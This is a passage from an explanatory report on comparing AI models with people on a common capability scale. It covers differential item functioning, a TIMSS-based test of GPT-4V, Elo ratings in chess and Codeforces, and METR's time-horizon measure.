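Scores can rise and fall together without a common ability behind them, because larger models usually do better at nearly everything. Suppose skill at arithmetic is s + u and skill at trivia is s + v, where s depends only on the model's size, and u and v are unrelated to size and to each other. If s, u and v have the same variance, the correlation between the two skills is 0.5 across all models, but zero among models of equal size because s is the same for all of them.

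Kearns tested how much of the correlation in the puzzle data comes from model size. Removing the part of each score predicted by the number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the common pattern but not most of it. The rest could still come from other features of training, since models of the same size may differ in the amount and quality of their training text.

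If larger models are better at everything because they have more of one general ability, then adjusting for size also removes some of the effect of that ability. A correlation could therefore fall after the adjustment whether or not larger models have more general ability. To tell which is true, researchers would have to train models of the same size on different material and see whether improvement at one kind of task carries over to unrelated kinds.

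Kearns's structured model takes size into account differently, by letting it influence the abilities themselves. In the simplest version, which leaves out size, one factor held 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors held 41%, 36% and 14%. Almost all of this change came from the structured model's conversion of scores to logits (log-odds), since that conversion alone, without size, gave 41%, 37% and 14%. The number of abilities an analyst finds can therefore depend on whether the scores are in percentages or log-odds.

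The structured model's advantage in prediction is also uncertain. Its mean squared error on held-out tasks was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, and it was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks. But the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task, on reasoning about sequences of events. Including size did improve the fit statistics that penalize extra parameters, so size probably belongs in such models, even if it doesn't settle how many abilities there are.

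Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, seemed to fit the contingent world because it was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. Early language models seemed to fit the deep world because predicting ordinary web text let them overtake specialized programs on many tasks.

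Burnham considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialized training data, which would make little sense if everything improved together. This is also inconclusive, since specialized training might still carry over to other tasks. A clearer test would be whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for correlate with scores on the rest, but this is hard to run because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

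How far we can trust a single axis in future depends on why it exists. If it exists only because developers keep improving their models on every benchmark together, a company that stopped doing so would produce a model that didn't fit the axis. Nobody designs people to do well on a list of benchmarks, so correlations among human abilities must have other causes, and those causes may not produce the same axis.

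### What people and models must have in common

None of the factor studies above included people. Factor analysis finds only abilities that vary within the group tested, so even a perfect single axis for models would leave out abilities that all models have or all models lack. Analyzing people and models separately would miss an ability that every person has and every model lacks, even though it could be the largest difference between the two groups. Judging where a ball will roll came close to being such an ability in the test where the volunteers scored 100%.

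Measurement invariance is the condition that would let people and models share a scale. It requires that a test taker's chance of answering an item correctly depend only on capability and not on which group the test taker belongs to:

P(correct | C, person) = P(correct | C, model)

A person and a model with the same capability C must have the same chance of answering an item correctly, for every item and at every level of C. If their chances differ on an item, that item shows differential item functioning. The groups may still differ in average capability, so it is not a violation if people answer a question correctly more often than models because people are more capable.

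Psychometricians distinguish degrees of invariance. The weakest requires the same items to go together in both groups. A stricter form also requires the items' slopes to match, so that each item separates test takers as sharply in one group as in the other. The strictest also requires the items' difficulties to match, which is necessary for comparing the groups' average capability. A shared capability scale for people and models therefore needs the strictest form, at least for enough items to link the two groups.

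Suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of question, all with a slope of 1 and no guessing. Textbook questions have D = 1 for both people and models. Questions about rolling balls have D = −1 for people and D = 3 for models. Suppose also that a person and a model both have C = 1.

| Question | D for people | D for models | Person (C = 1) | Model (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
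| Rolling ball | −1 | 3 | 88% | 12% |

An analyst who has estimated the difficulties from models alone will use D = 1 for the textbook questions and D = 3 for the rolling balls, for people as well as models. The person's average score is 69%. With those difficulties, a test taker with C = 3 would score 88% on the textbook questions and 50% on the rolling balls, which also averages 69%. The analyst therefore estimates the person's capability as 3, which is two units too high. The mistake is visible only in the separate results, because the person found the rolling balls easier than the textbook questions and the formula predicted the reverse. The same mistake on a larger scale ranked average people above experts in the first fit by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab.

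Calling the estimate two units too high assumes that the textbook questions are the fair ones. If we instead treat the rolling-ball questions as fair, with D = 3 for everybody, the person's 88% implies C = 5, and the textbook questions are unusually hard for people. The answers show only that the gap in difficulty between the two kinds of question differs by four units between people and models, not which kind has shifted. Somebody has to choose which questions to treat as fair, and in this example the person's position is either 1 or 5 depending on that choice.

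### How researchers test for differential item functioning

The usual test estimates item difficulties separately in each group, then links the two scales through anchor items that seem to work the same way in both. Any other item whose difficulty still differs by more than chance would explain has differential functioning. For example, if the anchors average D = 0 for people and D = 2 for models, the scales are two units apart. An item at 0.5 for people and 4.5 for models differs by four units, and subtracting the gap between the scales leaves two. A person's odds of success on that item are then about 7.4 times those of a model with the same capability. Another approach doesn't use a formula for difficulty. It matches test takers from the two groups on their total scores and compares how each matched pair does on the item.

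Either approach is difficult with small groups of people. For an item that about half of them answer correctly, the standard error of its difficulty is roughly 2/√n logits with n people. With twelve specialists the standard error is 0.58, so a single item's difficulty would have to shift by about 1.1 logits before we could distinguish that from chance. With 150 people, a shift of about 0.3 is enough. These figures leave out the error in the models' estimates, and a test of hundreds of items needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

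In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) show how common such shifts can be, although the groups they compare are languages. They gave just over 100 language models, each with fewer than 20 billion parameters, translated arithmetic problems from MGSM in 11 languages and multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU in seven. They fitted item response models separately in each language. As anchors, they used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages.

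After allowing for some languages being harder overall, about 48% of the remaining arithmetic questions and 32% of the multiple-choice ones differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shift was 1.14 logits in arithmetic and 1.50 in the multiple-choice questions. For a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty, a significant shift typically changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. On the multiple-choice test, the share of questions with significant shifts ranged from 21% in the least affected language to 69% in Swahili.

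The same models answered the same questions, and only the language changed. People and models differ in far more than language, so there is little reason to expect fewer shifts between them. However, small models are often weak in languages such as Swahili, and larger ones might show less difference. The choice of anchors also assumes that the most stable questions are neutral. If translation had made all of them equally harder, that would have appeared as a difference in overall capability.

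### A better fit can transfer worse

A more flexible formula is one way to handle items that behave oddly. Dhar and colleagues compared the one-, two- and three-parameter models. Each added parameter generally improved the fit within a single language, but the added parameters were less stable across languages than the difficulties were. For the arithmetic questions, agreement across languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 for the difficulties in the one-parameter model and 0.19 for the slopes in the two-parameter model.

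To see the practical effect, Dhar and colleagues used the fit in one language to choose the most informative half of the questions. They then ranked models by their scores on that half in another language, and compared this ranking with the one from the full test. The fits used 80% of the models, and the table gives the median rank correlation for the other 20%.

| Formula | What it estimates for each question | Arithmetic | Multiple choice |
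|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | Difficulty | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Two-parameter | Difficulty and slope | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Three-parameter | Difficulty, slope and guess rate | 0.96 | 0.73 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the formula that fitted best within one language transferred worst to another, because its extra parameters had picked up details that didn't hold in both. Choosing questions by the two-parameter model's difficulties alone, without using the slopes, still lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.80, which was most of the loss. Letting the slopes vary had therefore made the difficulties less transferable too. The arithmetic questions showed no such loss, probably because a calculation is much the same in any language and leaves little room for guessing.

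The experiment tested ways of choosing questions for a shorter test, which is less demanding than measuring the distance between two groups. Choosing questions by their average score worked as well as the one-parameter model, so the result is not an argument for using item response theory. But it suggests that an index could misplace people if it uses slopes estimated from AI models. A group that scores 90% on a benchmark is 27 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty if the slope is 0.08, as it is for WeirdML, and 10 points above it if the slope is 0.21, as it is for ARC-AGI. If a benchmark's slopes for people and for models differed by this much, the group's position would be wrong by about 17 points.

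### Are the same things hard for people and models?

Whole benchmarks can fall in the opposite order of difficulty for people and for models. Crowd workers solved 77% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI and 34.5% of the questions in MMLU. With MMLU corrected for guessing, ARC-AGI is about three logits easier than MMLU for such people. The order was reversed for the 2023 version of GPT-4, which answered most MMLU questions correctly but whose position on the index implies a score of about 2% on ARC-AGI. Different crowd workers took the two benchmarks, but that could hardly explain a reversal of this size.

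A question's difficulty can differ between people and AI models because a model may have seen the question during training, which makes it easier for the model but not for people. Models can also be more sensitive to wording. Kearns cites several studies in which trivial changes to a question, such as a paraphrase or new names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores. A person who can solve an arithmetic problem can normally still solve it when the names change.

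Ilić and Gignac also tested whether the categories used for human abilities describe models. They used a leading theory of human intelligence, which distinguishes abilities such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. They assigned each leaderboard task to one of these abilities and tried to fit that structure to the models' scores. No version with those divisions fitted acceptably, so they ended up with a general factor and a mixed one. This is evidence against even the weakest form of invariance, which requires that the same items go together in people and models. The evidence is limited because the leaderboard had few kinds of task and the researchers matched tasks to abilities by reading descriptions.

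Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, labelled 37 benchmarks with the human ability each seemed to need. They then compared those labels with how the benchmarks grouped together based on their rankings of 52 models. They used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters so that size would not dominate the rankings.

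Benchmarks in some of the human categories ranked models similarly. Two mathematics benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.86, and most of the school and university examinations in the collection had correlations above 0.7 with one another. In other categories, the rankings differed widely. Three tests of summarizing fell into three different clusters. Among the tests of common sense, SIQA, which asks about social situations, had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.06 with two tests about everyday events and physical objects, so a model's rank on SIQA is almost useless for predicting its rank on the other two.

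Zan and colleagues conclude that abilities which go together in people can be nearly unrelated in models. Their data support the claim about models, but no people took the benchmarks. The claim about people rests on general ideas about which abilities go together, and a group of people might also show a low correlation between social and physical common sense. Comparing models of similar size also lowers every correlation, for the same reason that a narrow sample reduces the share of variance explained by a general factor.

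Two test takers can also get the same total score by answering different questions correctly. Take three questions with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, all with a slope of 1. One test taker misses only the hardest question, and another misses only the easiest. The one-parameter model gives both the same capability estimate, because the estimate depends only on how many answers are correct. But at any capability, the first pattern of answers is e⁴, or about 55, times more probable than the second. Psychometricians use this kind of calculation, called person fit, to find examinees whose scores may not reflect their capability, for example because they copied answers or misread an instruction.

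The same calculation, applied to an AI model using question difficulties estimated from people, shows whether the model's answers would be plausible for a person with the same total score. If they wouldn't be, the formula still returns a number, but that number doesn't usefully place the model on the human scale. Leading models have an odd profile by human standards. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is 100%, yet the four-axis study by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put the leading models below human experts on abstract puzzles. Few mathematicians who could solve every problem in that tier would do poorly on abstract puzzles.

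Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field. The same problem applies to most human experts, who are also specialists. A professor of organic chemistry who took all 59 benchmarks would probably do very well on a few, moderately on some and badly on tests of programming or competition mathematics, so a single score would make the professor look like a mediocre generalist.

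### Three repairs and what they cost

Defenders of a common scale can restrict it to items that behave alike for people and models. This is standard practice in educational testing, and it would make the comparison sound if enough such items exist. Finding them requires answers from one or two hundred people per item, including specialists whose time is expensive. The restriction would also remove a third to a half of the questions if people and models differed as much as the languages did in the study by Dhar and colleagues.

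The scale that remains after this filtering also leaves out the abilities on which people and models differ most, so it can't support a general claim about which is more capable. The filter needs regular checks, because an item that worked the same way for people and 2024 models may not do so for people and 2026 models. The lab made a coarse version of this correction when it removed eight benchmarks, but it didn't run the item-level test that would have justified removing them.

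Adding axes keeps items that fit poorly on a single axis and lets people be strong on one axis and weak on another. The four-axis study's better predictions show that this helps. But every group then needs results on every axis, and the human data are too sparse for that. More axes also mean more slopes per benchmark, and slopes are the kind of parameter that transferred worst between languages. Extra axes don't remove differential functioning within an axis. With four axes, the distance between novices and experts is a single number only if somebody decides how much each axis should count.

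The modest option is to accept a scale that covers only one domain. We then can't compare results between domains, because nothing links a unit in chemistry to a unit in law. Epoch AI's domain scores provide that link for models by giving every domain the same two anchor models, but as a result they can't show one domain advancing faster than another. The advantage of a single-domain scale is that specialists and models can take the same questions, so we can compare them directly without assuming anything about trivia or rolling balls.

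Even so, limiting a scale to one domain does not guarantee invariance. A chemistry scale built on the WMDP questions would put the best models far ahead of chemists with PhDs. If those questions mostly test breadth of recall, as the lab believes, that lead would be weak evidence of who could plan a synthesis or work out why one had failed.

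## What do scales built from people's own results show?

The analysts in the previous sections mostly estimated difficulty from AI models' scores and then placed people on the resulting scale. We can instead estimate each question's difficulty from people's answers, hold it fixed, and then estimate a model's capability from its answers. School examinations and contests provide enough human results to do this, and they show how widely people differ as well as the average.

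### A school test taken in 56 countries and regions

Fang and colleagues built PATCH, a framework for testing language models with examinations that psychometricians have already validated on people. They used the 2011 round of the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which tests eighth-grade students. In each of 56 countries and regions, the TIMSS organisers typically drew a random sample of about 150 schools and about 4,000 of their students. The organisers released 88 of the mathematics questions, along with the students' answers and the estimated parameters of each question.

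The formula depends on the type of question. The 48 multiple-choice questions follow the three-parameter model, which has a guess rate, and 30 open questions marked right or wrong follow the two-parameter model. The other 10 questions allow partial credit, with scores of 0, 1 or 2, and each extra point has its own log-odds:

ln[P(1)/P(0)] = α(C − D + d)

ln[P(2)/P(1)] = α(C − D − d)

A positive d means that the first point is easier to get than the second.

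Fang and colleagues gave the questions, including their figures, to GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, and to Google's Gemini-Pro-Vision. They marked the answers by hand with the official scoring guide. They kept every question's parameters at the values estimated from students and searched for the C that made each model's answers most probable. Because C was the only unknown, they could place a model without testing hundreds of others.

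They repeated the test with 11 slightly different versions of the instructions and averaged the estimates of C, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This probably lowers the average a little, because an estimate becomes less precise as C rises above the difficulty of most questions. The usual formula for the average's error treats the estimates as independent, but all 11 runs used the same 88 questions, so the models' error bars are probably too narrow.

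### From percentages to item response scores

GPT-4V ranked ahead of Gemini-Pro-Vision and the average student in every country, whether Fang and colleagues used percentages or item response scores. Other positions changed, with Gemini-Pro-Vision rising from eighth to seventh, Chinese Taipei falling from third to fourth, and Hungary from 11th to 16th.

Ranks can change because a percentage counts every correct answer equally. In the two-parameter model, the estimate of C depends on the sum of the slopes (α) of the questions answered correctly, so one correct answer with α = 2 counts as much as two with α = 1. The three-parameter model also gives less credit for a correct answer to a hard multiple-choice question when the test taker has missed easier ones, since it may have been a guess.

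The 95% confidence intervals also became wider, because item response scores include uncertainty from the questions as well as from the test takers. GPT-4V's interval overlapped with that of South Korea, the best-performing country, which it had not done when scores were percentages. The evidence that GPT-4V beat the best national average was therefore weaker than it appeared from the percentages. The overlap doesn't prove that the two were equal, since intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant.

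### A whole distribution instead of one average

Most human baselines on AI benchmarks are a single percentage, but Fang and colleagues could plot the mean, the middle half of the students, and the 5th and 95th percentiles for each population in TIMSS. This distinguishes a model that beats the average student from one that beats nearly all of them. If capability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a model one unit above the mean still trails 16% of students, and a model must be 1.64 units above the mean to pass 95%.

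The averages are also precise. The organisers chose sample sizes that would keep the standard error of each country's mean at or below 0.035, which is the precision that about 800 independently picked students would give (1/0.035²). In practice, reaching that precision takes more students, because those at the same school tend to resemble each other.

However, the distribution covers one school grade and includes no mathematicians, so it can't show the distance from novice to expert.

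### Too easy for current models

Newer models have replaced GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro-Vision, and a test for eighth-graders is too easy to tell the newer ones apart. If all 88 questions had D = 1 and α = 1.7, with no guessing, a model with C = 3 would miss about three questions, one with C = 4 would miss 0.5 on average, and one with C = 5 would miss 0.1. The last two would probably both get full marks, although they are as far apart in capability as an average student and one at the 84th percentile.

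Few harder tests can be used with PATCH, which requires a clearly defined human population, published questions, and either the human answers or the item parameters. Many testing organisations keep their questions secret, either for commercial reasons, as with the SAT, an American college admission test, or to measure trends over time, as with PISA, an international school test. Fang and colleagues found that only certain years of TIMSS and PIRLS, a reading test for nine- and ten-year-olds, were ready to use. They also prepared harder sets from a 2008 TIMSS test of advanced mathematics and physics at the end of secondary school.

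*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses the same kind of test to examine whether models could replace people in pilot studies of new questions. It compares how people and models distribute their answers among the options, and whether questions hard for people are also hard for models. The same comparison matters for PATCH, which assumes that difficulties estimated from students also apply to models.

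### Elo ratings are a one-parameter model

Competitive games and programming contests provide human scales that extend much further up. Most of them use a rating system designed by Arpad Elo, which the US chess federation adopted in 1960, as *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) recounts. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) gives the version for a contestant rated R who attempts a problem rated D:

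P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

Since 10^x equals exp(x ln 10), we can rewrite this as

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R − D))), with α = ln 10/400 ≈ 0.0058

This is the one-parameter item response model, with the rating as capability and the same slope for every problem. A solver rated 400 points above a problem has 10 to 1 odds of solving it, or 2.3 logits, so one logit is about 174 points. Leads of 100, 200 and 800 points give the solver a 64%, 76% and 99% chance of success.

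In chess, the opponent takes the place of the problem, and P is the expected score, with a draw counting as half a point. Elo originally assumed that a player's performance from game to game follows a bell curve, but the logistic curve is very close to it.

An Elo scale has a fixed unit but no fixed zero, so a rating of 2000 in chess can't be compared with a rating of 2000 in a programming contest. Ratings also change after each contest, so they measure a person's standing among current rivals rather than performance on a permanent set of questions.

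### Chess: decades from club player to champion

An average club player has a chess rating of about 1500, and a national-level player has a rating of more than 2000. The top ten players in the world were above 2760 in 2012. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any person, 2882, in May 2014, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). That is 1,382 points, or 8.0 logits, above an average club player.

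Thompson and colleagues collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program played at a novice level, to 2019. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year on average. At that rate, programs would need 37 years to get from the rating of an average club player to the human record, set by Magnus Carlsen. Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. By July 2021 the program Stockfish was rated 3547, which is 665 points above Carlsen's record.

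Across these programs, ten times more compute for choosing moves during a game (not training compute) went with 242 more rating points, or 73 points per doubling. The table compares this figure with three others and converts the distance from club player to record into orders of magnitude (OOM).

| Evidence | Points per tenfold | Points per doubling | Club player to record, in OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
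| Programs from 1957 to 2019 | 242 | 73 | 5.7 |
| Deep Blue team's planning estimate | 200 | 60 | 6.9 |
| Stockfish, from speeding up the program | 329 | 99 | 4.2 |
| A 2026 neural-network engine, last tenfold only | 137 | 41 | 10.1 |

The Stockfish row comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which converts a rating gain ΔR into a speed-up of exp(ΔR/142.987). Doubling the speed therefore corresponds to a gain of 142.987 × ln 2 ≈ 99 points. The last row comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026). Its engine's rating rose from 1658 with no search to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in searches added much less than the increases at shallow depths. Since the gain varies with the starting point, the last column is only a rough guide.

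Fitting one line to all the chess programs overstates the effect of hardware because the estimate includes some of the gains from software, as with the pooled estimate for language models. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in ratings to computing power. But they also cite a study that found a modern program running on a 1994 personal computer would have matched Kasparov, years before Deep Blue did and with far less hardware.

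### Codeforces: a long upper tail of people

Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests. In 2024, one of its users, 123gjweq2, analysed the ratings of 89,352 people who had entered at least six contests and had competed in the previous six months. The median was 1143, the mean was 1205 and the standard deviation was 378 points, or 2.2 logits. A rating of 1900 was at the 94th percentile and 2400 was at the 99.2nd.

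The upper tail is much longer than a bell curve would produce. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put about 0.08% of people above 2400, but the real share was ten times larger. In May 2026, the leaderboard shown beside *Codeforces rating distribution* listed the user Benq first with 3792 points and the tenth-placed user with 3376. Benq was 2,649 points, or about 15 logits, above the 2024 median. A baseline that gave only an average and a standard deviation would lead readers to badly underestimate how far the best people are from everyone else.

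A rating's percentile depends on which contestants are included. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, discussed below, puts a rating of 808 at the 11th percentile of active contestants. *CodeElo* (2025), whose table covers all participants as of November 2024, puts 806 at the 31st. The two papers agree more closely at higher ratings, and both put a rating of about 1255 at the 62nd or 63rd percentile.

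The human scale also shifts over time. A 2024 leaderboard, shown beside *2023 Codeforces Rating Distribution*, listed the user tourist first with 4009 points. By May 2026, tourist had 3470. Changes in form and stronger rivals may explain the drop, but some rivals may also have used AI. Codeforces has banned AI tools during contests since September 2024, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the site can't check compliance and doesn't enforce the rule. If some contestants use AI, those who don't can lose points without getting worse, and problem ratings fall because more people solve the problems.

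### Codeforces: from below average to the top ten

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how OpenAI entered its models in simulated past contests and compared their ranks with the human contestants' ranks. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, June 2025) rated models without tools on newer problems. The later figures are for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose rating dhuamanilu (2026) posted on Codeforces, and for an agent built at Nanjing and Tsinghua universities, whose rating 网易 (NetEase, 2026) reported in *竞赛编程Agent进入全球前十！南大、清华新模型CF rating超3500*.

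| Reported | System | Rating | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4o | 808 | Simulated contests |
| February 2025 | o1-preview | 1258 | Simulated contests |
| February 2025 | o1 | 1673 | Simulated contests |
| February 2025 | o3, early version | 2724 | Simulated contests, ten submissions per problem |
| June 2025 | o4-mini-high | 2116 | No tools |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | No tools, one attempt |
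| July 2026 | Nanjing and Tsinghua agent | Above 3500 | Agent system |

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, rated slightly above the median person. Seventeen months later, Gemini 3 Deep Think had a rating that would have placed it seventh on the May 2026 human leaderboard.

In tests by Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, no model solved any problem rated above 3000, a level of problem that more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports a rating of 3455, based on 222 problems with a difficulty above 1500 from contests held between April and October 2025. According to the Elo formula, a contestant with that rating should have a 93% chance of solving a problem rated 3000.

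The ratings hide some very uneven performances. When o3 wrote 1,162 solutions to each problem, 59% were correct on one rated 2900 but under 1% were correct on another rated 1700. A single Elo rating can't predict both results.

### How a model gets a human rating

There are two common ways to calculate a model's rating. The first uses problem ratings. It finds the R that best explains which problems the model solved, just as PATCH finds C from the TIMSS questions. The second inserts the model into the final standings of a past contest and searches for the rating r at which the expected number of people ahead of it equals the actual number:

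people ahead = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − Rᵢ)/400))

The sum is over the human contestants, whose ratings are Rᵢ. *Solvita* (2026) uses this method but distinguishes the result from an official Codeforces rating, which depends on the site's own updates and eligibility rules.

If the one-parameter model described these contests well, an AI model would get about the same rating in every contest. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models in *When Elo Lies*, using the second method. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 contests and 948 in Division 4, the easiest division. MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 also got lower ratings in Division 4 than in Division 1, by 554 and 888 points respectively.

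The study used just two contests per division, so chance could explain part of these gaps. In one Division 1 contest, solving one problem instead of none changed DeepSeek's rating by 1,348 points. Penalties for failed submissions may also be a systematic cause. The study counted a model's failed submissions before its successful one, and in an easy contest, where many people solve most of the problems, these penalties can lower a model's rank by many places.

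Moving the correct submission to first place, with nothing else changed, raised a model's rating by up to 394 points. Repeating the same contests changed one model's average by 349 points. Zheng, Dong and colleagues conclude that ratings from different studies are comparable only if the conditions are the same. Their findings cast doubt on small differences in the table above, but not on the overall rise from 808 to 3455.

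A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. For o3, OpenAI used a ranking method to choose ten submissions from the 1,162 solutions. On one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 were correct, yet the model got credit for solving it. An earlier system, o1-ioi, scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) with the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, which placed it near the middle of the human contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold. A fair comparison has to use the same submission limit for people and models.

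### When no person can win

Models have beaten the best people at several programming contests, either live or on the same problems. An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 world finals for university teams, which would have put it in first place, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Ginsburg (2026) reports in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 IOI, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, while the best person scored 498.27.

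The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo in July 2026 gave an even clearer result. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithmic division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. A year earlier, OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter that division.

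Like a perfect score on a test, beating every opponent gives a lower limit for a rating but no upper limit. Suppose a system is compared with 12 people of equal rating, and the comparisons are independent. Its chance of beating them all is 32% if it is rated 400 points above them, 89% at 800 points and 99% at 1,200. Beating all 12 is therefore evidence against a lead of only 400 points, but it barely helps to distinguish a lead of 800 from one of 1,200.

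*OpenDeepThink* keeps its estimates finite with a prior, a bell curve of plausible ratings centred on 3,100 with a standard deviation of 500. If a model solved ten out of ten problems, all rated 3,500, its rating would be about 3,975. Halving the prior's standard deviation to 250 would lower that rating to about 3,760 with the same results. Harder problems would help only if enough people could solve them to give them a rating. For example, the results of the 12 AtCoder finalists can't determine the difficulty of the two problems that none of them solved.

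Chess reached this stage about twenty years ago. Thompson and colleagues use games between people and computers up to 2006, and only games between computers after that. Stockfish's 665-point lead over the best human player therefore depends on a chain of computer opponents. Games against people could hardly check it, because over 100 games the best human player would expect to score 2.1 points if the lead were 665 and 1.2 points if it were 765. Researchers can still measure differences between engines, but can no longer learn much from them about the gap between engines and people.

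Human working time can sometimes measure a gap between people and AI that win rates can't. In AtCoder's heuristic division, contestants keep improving a solution to an open-ended task, so in principle they could keep working after the contest until they matched an AI system's score. Przemysław Dębiak, who narrowly beat OpenAI's system there in 2025, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its 2026 score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

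## Can task difficulty be fixed in advance, by human working time or by rated demands?

Human working time can also indicate how difficult a task is before any AI model has attempted it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the Berkeley research non-profit METR, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Other researchers have an AI model read each task and rate how much the task requires abilities such as logical reasoning. Under both methods, a task's difficulty stays the same when developers release new models, unlike on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

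### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a program that checks the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and they have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimate in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each task typically gets about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid set of times and used an expert's estimate of the length.

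Write t for a task's length in minutes and h for a model's time horizon. For each model, METR fits the curve

logit(P) = α(log₂ h − log₂ t)

This is the two-parameter item response model with D = log₂ t and C = log₂ h, so one unit of capability is one doubling of task length. The human times fix D, so the fit estimates only C and α. The slope α is set per AI model, not per task.

METR put the horizon of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so C = log₂ 137 = 7.1. The table shows the predicted chances of success with an illustrative slope of 0.6.

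| Task length | D | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.9 | 87% |
| 30 minutes | 4.9 | 79% |
| 1 hour | 5.9 | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 7.1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 7.9 | 38% |
| 8 hours | 8.9 | 25% |

METR also publishes 80% horizons. The logit of 0.8 is 1.39, so in this example the 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings below 137 minutes, or about 28 minutes. It comes from the same two numbers as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that better results on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because they flatten the whole curve.

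A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. When a model attempted one task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, with chances that depended only on task length, the figure would have been about 60%.

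The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR defines a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, so someone who already knows the project would need less time. METR also does not count a collection of short tasks as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many people could divide the work.

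### Time horizons in November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's older tasks had become almost too easy to measure models' abilities. In its January update, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May it considered any measured horizon above 16 hours unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This is a milder form of the problem with perfect scores, because when a model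 solves most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the 50% point.

The update also covers work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't apply to a 27-hour task if only an expert can assess the result.

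### Does every doubling add the same difficulty?

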